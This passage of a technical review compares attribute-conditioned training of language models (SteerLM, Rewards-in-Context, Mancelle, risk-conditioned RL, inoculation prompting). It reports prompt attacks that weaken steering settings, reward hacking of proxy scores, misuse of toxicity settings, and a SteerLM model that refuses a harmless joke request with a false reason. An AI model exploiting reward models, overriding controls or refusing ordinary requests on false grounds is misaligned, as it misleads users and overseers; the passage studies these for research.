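Wang and colleagues then used the best scorer to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They compared DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Both PPO and REINFORCE need a baseline, an estimate of how much reward to expect, so that training can favour responses that do better than expected. PPO trains a second network to estimate it. REINFORCE, in the version used here, samples four responses to each prompt and compares each with the average of the other three:

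$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big(R_i-\frac13\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $J$ is the objective and $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$ after subtracting the KL penalty. If the four rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the differences are 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. Training makes the best response more probable and the worst less probable, and has no direct effect on the other two.

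| Model | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, weighted by preference strength | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

REINFORCE scored 26 points more than PPO on Arena Hard with the same reward model and prompts. Wang and colleagues found that REINFORCE was also much better at raising the reward. They suggest that PPO's second network gives biased and unstable estimates of the expected reward, while the average of the other samples gives an unbiased estimate.

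REINFORCE also made the answers 27% longer. Its high AlpacaEval score, which corrects for length, suggests that the extra text was useful. However, Wang and colleagues again used MT Bench to help choose which versions to keep. GPT-4 Turbo graded all three benchmarks, and they warn that it may be too weak to judge answers at this level. If the grader and the reward model make the same mistakes, a model can exploit them without losing points on these benchmarks.

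Still, changing the reinforcement learning algorithm made far more difference here than the choice between PPO and SteerLM made in *HelpSteer2*. One short PPO run is therefore a poor guide to what RLHF can achieve, and SteerLM's narrow lead over that run on MT Bench does not establish that conditioning is better.

The change of method does not show the opposite either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* includes no attribute-conditioned model, and its models started from a stronger model than those in *HelpSteer2*, so the scores in the two papers are not comparable. Wang and colleagues may have changed methods because the data limit what conditioning can achieve, which matters more when a model already writes better answers than most of those in the dataset. They do not give this reason, and SteerLM 2.0, like REINFORCE, trains on its own samples, so only a direct comparison could test it.

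All SteerLM results in these comparisons come from NVIDIA, which developed the method. The reimplementation by Abadal Lloret and colleagues changed too much of the method to serve as an independent check. In a proper replication, researchers would train SteerLM 2.0 and REINFORCE from the same model, with the same scorer, prompts and number of samples, and choose the final versions using a benchmark excluded from the reported results.

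## How well attributes can be set, and what it costs in quality

The benchmark comparisons used a single default setting for each SteerLM model. A user who changes the setting also needs to know whether the attribute changes, whether it reaches the requested value, and whether other attributes stay the same. For example, if a user raises the humour setting from 2 to 8, measured humour might rise from 2 to only 5, which is 3 points short of the request, while helpfulness falls from 8 to 6.

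*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tests models that receive their requests in ordinary prompts, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. It measures miscalibration, where a requested attribute changes too much or too little, separately from side effects, where attributes change that the user did not mean to alter. Calibration improved somewhat within model families, but every model had severe side effects. More detailed instructions and an explicit scale from 1 to 10 helped only slightly.

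*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses a simple measure of side effects. If $M_0$ is the unsteered model's score on some test and $M(\alpha)$ is its score at steering strength $\alpha$, the loss is

$$\Delta M(\alpha)=M_0-M(\alpha)$$

The tests cover language quality, general abilities such as knowledge and mathematics, and safety. NVIDIA's demonstrations of SteerLM measure how the chosen attribute responds but do not report whether results in these areas get worse, so they support only part of the claim that users can control a model without making its answers worse.

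### SteerLM's toxicity and humour settings

Dong and colleagues tested the toxicity setting of SteerLM 43B on 100 prompts from Anthropic's red-team dataset, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. They picked conversations at random from those with the most inappropriate responses and used only the opening message of each as a prompt. Google's Perspective API scored the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1.

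| Model and toxicity setting | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| SteerLM, 0 (default) | 0.063 |
| SteerLM, 3 | 0.086 |
| SteerLM, 6 | 0.096 |
| SteerLM, 9 | 0.104 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, no setting | 0.066 |

The score rises with each higher setting, so the setting affects the attribute. More than half of the increase comes between 0 and 3, and the later increases may be noise. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the increases from 3 to 6 and from 6 to 9 are each smaller than the standard error of the difference, but the total increase from 0 to 9 is nearly three times that error.

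The evidence that the model reaches the requested value is much weaker. With toxicity set to 9, the top of SteerLM's scale, the average answer scores only 0.104 out of 1 on Perspective. Perspective's scale may not match the Open Assistant ratings that SteerLM learned from. Dong and colleagues also do not report the distribution of scores, so the average could mean that all the answers are slightly toxic or that about a tenth of them are extremely toxic. The other settings may also have held toxicity down. If quality and helpfulness stayed at their default of 9, the model was asked for a highly toxic answer of the highest quality, a combination that raters probably gave to few responses.

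Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM's humour setting with two prompts. When asked to tell a joke, the model told one at a setting of 9, but at 6 or lower it replied that it didn't know any. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at settings from 0 to 3, added a cheeky reminder to brush your teeth at 6, and gave the flirtatious answer "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9.

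Two prompts are only an illustration, but they show losses in quality that an average humour score would not reveal. At the default humour setting of 0, the model refuses a harmless request for a joke and gives a false reason. Dong and colleagues suggest that this suits chatbots that have to stay formal, but most users who ask for a joke want one. At 9, the answer about the day is funnier but no longer useful as advice. The joke prompt also suggests that the setting can take effect abruptly rather than gradually, since nothing changes up to 6.

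### HelpSteer's verbosity and complexity settings

The HelpSteer model provides figures for two attributes that users might plausibly want to adjust. Wang and colleagues report that raising the verbosity setting increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, or by a factor of 2.7. Raising the complexity setting increased the reading grade from 8.5 to 9.1. This is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school year needed to understand a text:

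$$0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

An increase of 0.6 in reading grade is small. Lengthening sentences by about one and a half words would produce it, as would adding one syllable every 19 words. At the default setting, the HelpSteer model's answers were 1.2 grades above those of the RLHF model built on the same base, so switching models changed the reading grade twice as much as moving the complexity setting across its whole range.

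However, the formula may understate the change in complexity, because it counts only words, sentences and syllables. Asked what gravity is, the model explained at low complexity that it pulls things together and causes the tides. At high complexity it mentioned the curvature of spacetime, which a reader would need more physics to understand. Length is also a rough measure of verbosity, because the raters judged verbosity relative to what the prompt called for.

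Wang and colleagues do not report the values between the two ends of each range, or how they set the other attributes. The default model, which is set to 4 for both verbosity and complexity, averaged 1,193 characters and a reading grade of 8.7 on MT Bench. Neither figure matches the top of its range in the demonstration, so the demonstration probably used different prompts or other values for the remaining attributes. The paper also gives no benchmark scores for the short or simple answers, so a developer cannot tell whether the 422-character answers left out padding or necessary information.

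### What each label contributes

Wang and colleagues also retrained the model with one label left out at a time, which gives indirect evidence of what each label controls. They used perplexity as an indicator of incoherence, so lower perplexity is better.

| Label removed | MT Bench | TruthfulQA (%) | Perplexity | Reading grade | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 56.1 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
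| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 57.5 | 3.07 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 54.7 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 53.8 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 53.7 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 52.2 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |

They conclude that SteerLM can use each attribute effectively, because removing a label worsens the score that measures it. The table supports this well for verbosity and complexity. Answers are shortest without the verbosity label, and the reading grade drops most without the complexity label.

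The results for correctness and coherence are less clear. Removing the verbosity label lowers the TruthfulQA score by 4 points, nearly three times as much as removing the correctness label, and raises perplexity far more than removing the coherence label. Either the labels carry information about one another or TruthfulQA and perplexity are poor measures of correctness and coherence, and this experiment is not enough to tell which. Each row also seems to come from a single training run, so some differences could be due to chance.

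Without the correctness label, the answers became less accurate and their reading grade went up. Wang and colleagues see a risk that models will learn to sound sophisticated without being right.

The rise in TruthfulQA from 56.1% to 57.5% without the helpfulness label is too small to prove much. The label may be largely redundant, because the other four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variation in human ratings of helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness, so a model trained without the helpfulness label still learns most of the same information from the correctness label. However, the MT Bench score fell by 0.37 without the helpfulness label, so the information the other attributes don't capture seems to matter for general answers.

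### Why attributes cannot be set freely

SteerLM accepts any combination of attribute values, but it can learn only from the combinations in its training data. Wang and colleagues published correlations showing that correctness and helpfulness are even more closely linked in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
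|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A teacher who wants wrong but otherwise well-written and useful answers for a multiple-choice test might request a helpfulness of 4 and a correctness of 1. If the two ratings in HelpSteer2 are linearly related, the predicted correctness for a helpfulness of 4 is about 4, and actual ratings typically differ from that by 0.4 points. A correctness of 1 is then about seven standard deviations away. The exact figure means little because ratings are whole numbers on a short scale, but such responses must be very rare.

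The language model learns from predicted labels, not these human ratings, but a predictor trained on strongly correlated ratings will tend to make correlated predictions. With so few examples of the teacher's combination, the training data hardly determine the output. The model might follow the helpfulness value, the correctness value, or produce something in between.

Verbosity is a better candidate for being set independently, since its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06, but its extreme values are uncommon. HelpSteer2's verbosity ratings average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.76. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, only about 2% of responses are nearest to 4 for verbosity and 2% are nearest to 0. For complexity, about 0.5% are nearest to 4. A user who asks for maximum complexity is therefore relying on a small part of the data, and raters often disagreed about complexity.

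A good test of control would include requests that go against the correlations. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* does this for reading difficulty and formality, comparing requests to move both in the same direction with requests to move them in opposite directions. SteerLM's published demonstrations change one attribute at a time, so they do not show what happens when two requests conflict.

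### The same number can mean different things

NVIDIA lowered its default settings for complexity and verbosity from 4 to 2 when it moved to the HelpSteer2 ratings. Wang and colleagues explain that the new dataset's responses are more complex and about three times as long. Average length rose from 497 characters in HelpSteer to 1,493 in HelpSteer2, while the average verbosity rating rose only from 1.5 to 2.0, so a request for a verbosity of 4 now meant a much longer response than before.

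They do not report benchmark scores at both settings, so how much keeping the old default would lower the scores is unknown. If an application sends `verbosity:4` to a SteerLM model, an update to the rating data can change the model's answers even though the request stays the same, and the developer then has to tune the setting again.

The fine-tuning data also affect answer length. The SteerLM model trained on Daring Anteater wrote answers of 1,444 characters on average, while the one trained on Open Assistant wrote 1,001. The same attribute prediction model supplied the labels for both. If both models also received the default request for a verbosity of 2, then the first model's answers were 44% longer at the same verbosity setting.

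Wang and colleagues evaluated SteerLM 2.0 at only one combination of attribute values, so its benchmark scores do not show whether it matches requested values more closely than the original SteerLM.

### Trade-off curves in Rewards-in-Context

Some attributes conflict even when the model follows its settings perfectly. For example, an assistant that refuses every risky question is harmless but often unhelpful. In such cases, a fair comparison covers the whole range of available compromises. A compromise is Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves one attribute without making another worse, and all such compromises form the Pareto front.

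Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured these fronts in *Rewards-in-Context* for a method very similar to SteerLM. They scored each training response with several reward models and rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then added the scores, rounded to one decimal place, after the prompt and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to produce the response. In a test with a single reward, the obtained score rose with the requested one.

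Few training responses scored highly on two rewards at once, so the method adds further rounds of training on the model's own samples. Yang and colleagues requested the maximum for every reward except one, chose that one at random, and generated responses to 20,000 prompts. They kept each response that had at least one score in the top 30% for that reward. They then trained the conditional model on these responses and on others selected in the same way from the original dataset.

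Users of this method state how much each reward matters to them, as weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and a formula turns the weights into requested scores. With $N$ rewards, each between $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ in the training data, the request is

$$R_i=\begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i\ge \tfrac1N\\[2pt] r_i^{\min}+N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A user who gives humour a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3 requests the maximum for humour and 60% of the scale for helpfulness. A simpler rule, which sets each request in proportion to its weight (here 70% and 30% of the scale), gave worse results in the experiments. Under that rule, a user who cares equally about both would request only average humour and helpfulness, even if the model can do better on both.

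Yang and colleagues compared their conditioning method with two others on 2,000 test prompts. Multi-objective RLHF trains a separate model with PPO for each set of reward weights. Rewarded Soups trains one model per reward with PPO, then averages the models' parameters according to the user's weights. Compared with both, conditioning achieved better trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness and between humour and helpfulness. On summaries of Reddit posts, it also achieved better trade-offs between human preference and faithfulness to the post.

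| Method | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, five sets of weights | 1,477 |
| Rewarded Soups | 623 |
| Conditioning only | 54 |
| Conditioning with two rounds on its own samples | 153 |

The full conditioning method saves more computation when a developer needs more compromises. Five RLHF models took 1,477 GPU-hours, or about 295 each, so the method saves about nine-tenths of the computation when it replaces all five, but about half when the developer needs a single fixed compromise.

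On the summarisation task, attribute conditioning also had a better starting point. Llama 2 was already faithful to the posts before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on preferred summaries made it less so, and both RLHF methods started from that fine-tuned model. Some of conditioning's lead on faithfulness may therefore come from skipping this fine-tuning, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but RLHF could skip it too.

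More importantly, the fronts consist of proxy scores. The reward models that labelled the training data also scored the results, without human judges or a separate gold reward model. The fronts therefore show how much helpfulness, as measured by the reward model, a user gives up for humour, but they could look just as good if both scores were over-optimised. They are still the best available evidence on the trade-off between attributes, because the SteerLM demonstrations include no such fronts.

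### Mancelle's separate control channel

SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context both put the requested attribute values in the same text as the user's message. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steerable by Design* that this makes control fragile. They built two models, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, that receive their settings through a separate channel.

Their argument starts from how an ordinary model predicts text. Let $f$ be some property of the upcoming text, such as whether it comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. The model has to guess this property from the context $c$, the words so far. Its probability for the next token $t$ is therefore

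$$P(t\mid c)=\sum_f P(f\mid c)\,P(t\mid c,f)$$

Whoever writes the context can shift the guess $P(f\mid c)$, perhaps with only a few sentences in the style of Reddit. If the model receives $f$ as an input instead, it only has to compute $P(t\mid c,f)$, which doesn't depend on that guess.

The method extends the pretraining experiment by Korbak, Shi and colleagues, which used one good token and one bad token, to hundreds of properties. It has four main parts:

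- **Properties.** A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them recognisable topics or styles, supplied 65,536 candidates. Castillo and colleagues removed the unclear ones and grouped the rest into 844 units for the larger model.
- **Labels.** They cut the training text into segments of roughly 100 to 250 tokens. For each segment they list some units that are active in it and some that are not.
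- **Channel.** One network, the encoder, reads the list. A second network, the decoder, writes the text and can look at the encoder's output, but nothing flows back from the text to the encoder.
- **Splicing.** At 15% of the boundaries between segments, they swapped in a continuation from elsewhere. The preceding text is then a poor guide to what follows, so the decoder learns to rely on the list.

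The model also learns to predict the units of the next segment, so it can write without instructions from a user. The user steers it by shifting these predictions towards a chosen concept.

### Steering compared with a SteerLM-style baseline

Castillo and colleagues compared Mancelle-3B with several versions of Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model of similar size. One version imitates SteerLM. They fine-tuned it on about 361,000 conversations whose replies express a given concept. Each prompt started with up to four of Mancelle's units, each followed by a level from 0 to 10. Another version learned from the same conversations, but with a written instruction in place of the units and levels.

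The test used 100 concepts, such as terms related to electrical circuits, each paired with ten unrelated instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, graded each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared, how well the reply followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The table shows each method at the strength that gave its highest concept score.

| Model and method | Concept | Instruction following | Fluency |
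|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, signal from examples of the concept | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle, signal from a description, with learned correction | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Mancelle, signal from a description, by similarity alone | 1.10 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style list | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on written instructions | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia, written instruction without that fine-tuning | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
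| Pythia, steering vector | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, written instruction only | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

Side effects need to be measured separately from the concept score. The steering vector, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity, gets about the same concept score as the SteerLM-style model, but its replies are barely intelligible.

Mancelle's best steering score is 1.31, compared with 1.13 for the SteerLM-style model, and Castillo and colleagues write that the SteerLM-style model steers less strongly. But Mancelle's best score uses a signal computed from 144 example texts per concept, while the SteerLM-style model receives only labels derived from a one-sentence description. When Mancelle's signal also comes from the description, it scores 1.10 or 1.14, practically the same as the SteerLM-style model, which follows instructions better and writes slightly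 more fluently. On undisturbed prompts, the separate channel therefore shows no advantage over a SteerLM-style list with similar information.

Written instructions worked much better than the list (1.61 against 1.13) with the same base model and conversations. This agrees with Abadal Lloret and colleagues' earlier finding that labels in words work better than labels in numbers. The comparison here is less controlled, because the instruction names the concept itself, while the list only approximates it with four units.

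Qwen2.5-3B, which had far more training, reached 1.19 with only a written instruction, and its replies were the most fluent in the table. NVIDIA's demonstrations lack this baseline, so they do not show whether a user could get equally short or funny answers by asking an RLHF model for them. An attribute string is worth using with a capable model only if it does more than a plain request.

The SteerLM-style model also differs from NVIDIA's method. Its attributes are topics instead of ratings, and a fixed rule chose the levels, so the test cannot show whether requesting level 8 produces more of an attribute than requesting level 3.

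Castillo and colleagues did vary the strength for Mancelle. The scores below use the signal from examples, and quality is the harmonic mean of instruction following and fluency.

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Quality | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.19 |

Up to a strength of 2, almost nothing changes. Between 3 and 6, the concept score more than triples. At 6, the loss in quality, $\Delta M$, is 0.14, which is small next to the gain of about 1 point in the concept score. The concept score was still rising at 6 and no higher strengths were tested, so these results do not show where quality would start to collapse.

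### How reliable the scores are, and what the channel costs

Three people graded 150 of the replies without knowing GPT-5.6 Luna's scores. Their concept scores matched the model's in 60% of cases, about as often as they matched each other's (54%). For instruction following, the correlation between human and model scores was only 0.30, and people agreed with each other hardly any better. The model also tended to score fluency lower than people did. It gave a 1 in 73 of the 88 cases where a person gave a 2, so a fluency score near 1 does not mean the text is hard to read. The concept scores are therefore reasonably trustworthy, but small differences in instruction-following scores are not.

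Mancelle-3B did slightly worse than the comparable Pythia model on most tests of general ability, for example 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to training the model nearly ten times on the same 54 billion tokens, but they do not test whether fresh data would close the gap. Labelling those tokens took 5–10% of the computing budget, and labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much compute as the pretraining run.

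The smaller model, Mancelle-400M, allows a fairer test of the design because Castillo and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model of nearly the same size, trained on the same data with the same recipe. Mancelle-400M could be steered far more strongly or more fluently than the ordinary model could with any method they tried.

### Whether text in the prompt can override the setting

The benefit of a separate channel appears when the prompt works against the setting. Castillo and colleagues added prompt text designed to remove the chosen concept from the reply. In one test, Mancelle kept 92% of its concept score when its signal came from examples and 88% when it came from a description. The model fine-tuned on written instructions kept 85%, and the SteerLM-style model kept 73%. In a harsher test, where the attacker had access to the model's internals, Mancelle kept 81%, while the two fine-tuned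 versions of Pythia each kept less than half.

So text in the prompt can considerably weaken a SteerLM-style setting. A separate channel resists this better but is not immune. It also doesn't protect against someone who can change the model's internal activity directly, and Castillo and colleagues note that text might still influence the units the model predicts for itself.

Whether the setting or the prompt should take priority depends on who controls each. When SteerLM refused to tell a joke because humour was set to 0, the setting overrode a reasonable request. A company that wants its children's tutor to stay polite would want this behaviour, but a user who chose the settings themselves would probably prefer the latest message to count for more.

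### The misuse objection

Anyone who wants abusive text could easily use a toxicity setting that goes up to 9. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that toxic or violent output has legitimate uses, such as hostile characters in games and red-teaming, where developers provoke bad behaviour to find weaknesses. A provider can let ordinary users adjust only some of the attributes and reserve the rest for people who show an acceptable purpose. Dong and colleagues also prefer giving developers explicit control over a model's values to imposing values that developers cannot change. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about harmful reward settings, which they say affects all conditional training, and recommend additional checks and filters.

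Restricting the settings can work when a company runs the model on its own servers and its software writes the attribute string. It cannot work for a model that is publicly available, such as the 13-billion-parameter SteerLM that NVIDIA released for download, because anyone who runs a copy can write any string. A developer who wants to publish a model could instead leave the most toxic responses out of the training data, but this would also remove the setting for games and red-teaming.

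It is unclear how much the setting helps someone misuse the model. Moving it from 0 to 9 raised the average toxicity score by only 0.04 on prompts chosen to be provocative, and a determined person can fine-tune any open model on abusive text. But Perspective rates the language of a response, so a polite, detailed answer to a dangerous request could score close to zero. The measurements therefore provide little evidence about whether a high toxicity or violence setting makes the model more willing to give dangerous help, or whether a setting of 0 prevents it.

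## Experiments that combine conditioning with reinforcement learning

SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context use imitation to train a model to follow attribute settings, but reinforcement learning can also do this. A developer can include a setting in the model's input, have the model generate responses, and train it to increase a reward that depends on the setting. The resulting model combines the control of conditioning with the optimisation of RLHF, and it may over-optimise at some settings and not at others.

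### Control and optimisation pressure in one objective

Suppose a developer has several reward models, $r_1$ to $r_N$, for qualities such as helpfulness and humour. The user gives each a weight, and the weights $w$ sum to 1. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w)}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

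For fixed weights, this is the RLHF objective with a mixed reward. Training repeatedly samples new weights and conditions the model on them, so the model learns a different behaviour for each mix. At the optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta\big)$. A developer can therefore use the weights to change what training optimises and, independently, use $\beta$ to change how strongly it does so.

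In an invented example, the reference model answers "Why is the sky blue?" with a plain explanation 58% of the time, an explanation with a joke 40% of the time, and a string of puns that explains nothing 2% of the time. In that order, the answers score 2, 1 and 0 for helpfulness and 0, 2 and 4 for humour, although people find the puns tiresome.

| Humour weight | β | Plain explanation | With a joke | Puns | KL from the reference model (nats) |
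|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 64% | 34% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 79% | 20% | under 1% | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 26% | 63% | 11% | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | under 1% | 12% | 88% | 3.18 |

Weakening the penalty does no harm when the humour weight is 0.25, but it fills most of the output with puns when the weight is 0.75. At $\beta=0.25$, the KL divergence differs by a factor of nearly 30 between these two weights, so optimisation pressure can vary even when the penalty is fixed. A developer who checks for over-optimisation only at the default setting could miss it.

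In 2024, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues published Conditional Language Policy, a framework that trains models on an objective of this kind. It mixes parameters according to the weights during training, so training improves the mixtures that users will get. Rewarded Soups, by contrast, averages parameters only after training. The researchers reported that Conditional Language Policy achieved better trade-off curves than existing methods on two summarisation datasets.

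Such curves show how well the weights control the scores. *MATO* (2026) compared several methods by shifting weight from helpfulness to humour in steps of 0.2. Multi-objective RLHF and Rewards-in-Context produced smooth, well-spread curves, while methods that only describe the weights in a prompt produced uneven ones. Over-optimisation can still occur when the curve is smooth. In the example above, increasing the humour weight at $\beta=0.25$ raises the humour score smoothly while the answers turn into puns.

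### A setting for caution

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a single reward and a setting, the risk level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, that controls how much weight rare bad responses get. At $\alpha=0.2$, training maximises the average reward of the worst fifth of responses to each prompt, and at $\alpha=1$ it maximises the average over all responses. The average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses is called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance.

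Suppose one model always gets a reward of 6, while another gets 9 in 90% of cases and −10 in the rest. The second model has the higher average, 7.1, but the worst half of its cases average 5.2 and the worst fifth average −0.5, so the first model scores higher under a cautious setting.

Sorting samples to find the worst ones gives a noisy training signal. Liu and colleagues instead use an equivalent definition:

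$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $G$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, and $\eta$ is a threshold that a second, small network predicts for each prompt and risk level. Every response above the threshold gets a credit of $\eta$, and any response below it gets $\eta$ minus its shortfall divided by $\alpha$. With a threshold of 9, the response that scored −10 gets a credit of −29 at $\alpha=0.5$ and −86 at $\alpha=0.2$, so a lower, more cautious $\alpha$ penalises it more heavily. In each training round, the algorithm draws prompts and risk levels, samples responses, and updates both the language model and the threshold network.

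Liu and colleagues compared three ways of giving the model its risk level:

- **Prompt:** the risk level appears as text before the user's prompt.
- **Final layer:** the risk level changes the weights of the layer that turns the model's internal state into word probabilities.
- **Attention:** the risk level changes some of the weights in the attention layers.

The last two methods store several sets of weight adjustments and use a small network to determine the mixture for each risk level. Liu and colleagues have this network learn the mixture because the effect of $\alpha$ is far from linear, especially near zero.

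Both methods that change the weights controlled risk better than the text prompt did. Attention conditioning was only slightly better than final-layer conditioning, whereas it had a clear advantage in Conditional Language Policy. Compared with a model trained for a fixed risk level, attention conditioning added only 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time. Final-layer conditioning raised peak memory from about 13 to 23 GiB.

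### Results at risk levels absent from training

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at the levels in between. They compared the attention-conditioned model with separate models trained for each level using an earlier risk-averse version of RLHF. The table covers two of their three tasks: giving harmless replies and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Each score is the CVaR at the tested level, and higher is better.

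| Model | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Positive reviews, α = 0.2 | Positive reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| The same, with the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Blend of two separate models' outputs | 7.20 | 8.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
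| Trained separately at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

One conditioned model almost matched separate models trained for each level, even at levels it had not trained on. If every training run needs the same number of updates, training this model takes little more computation than one of the five separate runs it replaces. Liu and colleagues also proved that the shortfall at a level not used in training is at most the shortfall on the training levels plus a term proportional to the gap between that level and the training levels. The constant in that term is unknown for a real model, so the proof shows why interpolation can work but cannot be used to predict how well it will work.

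The results are less convincing evidence that users need the setting. On harmlessness, the model trained only at $\alpha=0.1$ came within 0.06 points of the conditioned model at both levels in the table, a smaller difference than the variation of about 0.2 between training runs. A developer could therefore release the most cautious model with no setting and lose almost nothing. The model trained at $\alpha=0.1$ also beat the one trained at $\alpha=0.9$ when tested at 0.8, where the less cautious model should have had the advantage, so some of the separate models were probably far from their optimum.

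On film reviews at $\alpha=0.8$, the cautious model scored 0.79 and the conditioned model 0.90. This is a better reason for having a setting, but the difference is smaller than its standard error, given five training runs per model and standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.20.

### What these scores reveal about over-optimisation

Liu and colleagues scored the results with each task's reward or cost model. Training raised these proxy scores, but they do not measure whether quality fell at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that optimising a learned proxy may lead to reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored, and they recommend human evaluation.

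In one partial check, the language model Gemma 4 rated the safety of the responses from 0 to 10. On harmlessness, the conditioned model beat the model before fine-tuning in every comparison, so the improvement was not purely an artefact of the cost model. At $\alpha=0.2$, Gemma rated the separately trained model higher than the conditioned model 56% of the time, although their proxy scores were practically equal.

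This check compares only finished models, so it does not show whether safety peaked earlier in training. A safety rating also does not measure usefulness. A vague, unhelpful reply can be harmless, and a model with 70 million parameters may produce such replies more easily than good ones.

CVaR also does not protect against reward-model errors at the top of the scale, because it targets responses with low scores. It therefore does not target the earlier response C, which is wrong but overrated. At a low risk level, C gains no immediate advantage over other responses above the threshold, because they all get the same credit. But as training removes the worst responses, the threshold rises, and merely good responses eventually fall below it while C stays above.

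Gold scores have not been measured for Conditional Language Policy or risk conditioning at each setting and at several points in training. If the gold score peaked at different times for different settings, a developer could strengthen the KL penalty only for the settings where it is needed.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting reverses attribute conditioning, which labels good responses so that users can request them. A developer puts an instruction to misbehave before training examples that contain the unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. The developer then omits the instruction when people use the model.

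Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed the effect with supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never answered other questions in Spanish, but it still often used capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but no longer used capitals.

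Their explanation is that the instruction reduces how much training has to change the model. If a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction reduces the loss on that word from 4.6 nats to 0.05. Training with the instruction therefore puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere. Consistent with this, in their experiments with insecure code, prompts that did not describe the unwanted behaviour failed to inoculate against it.

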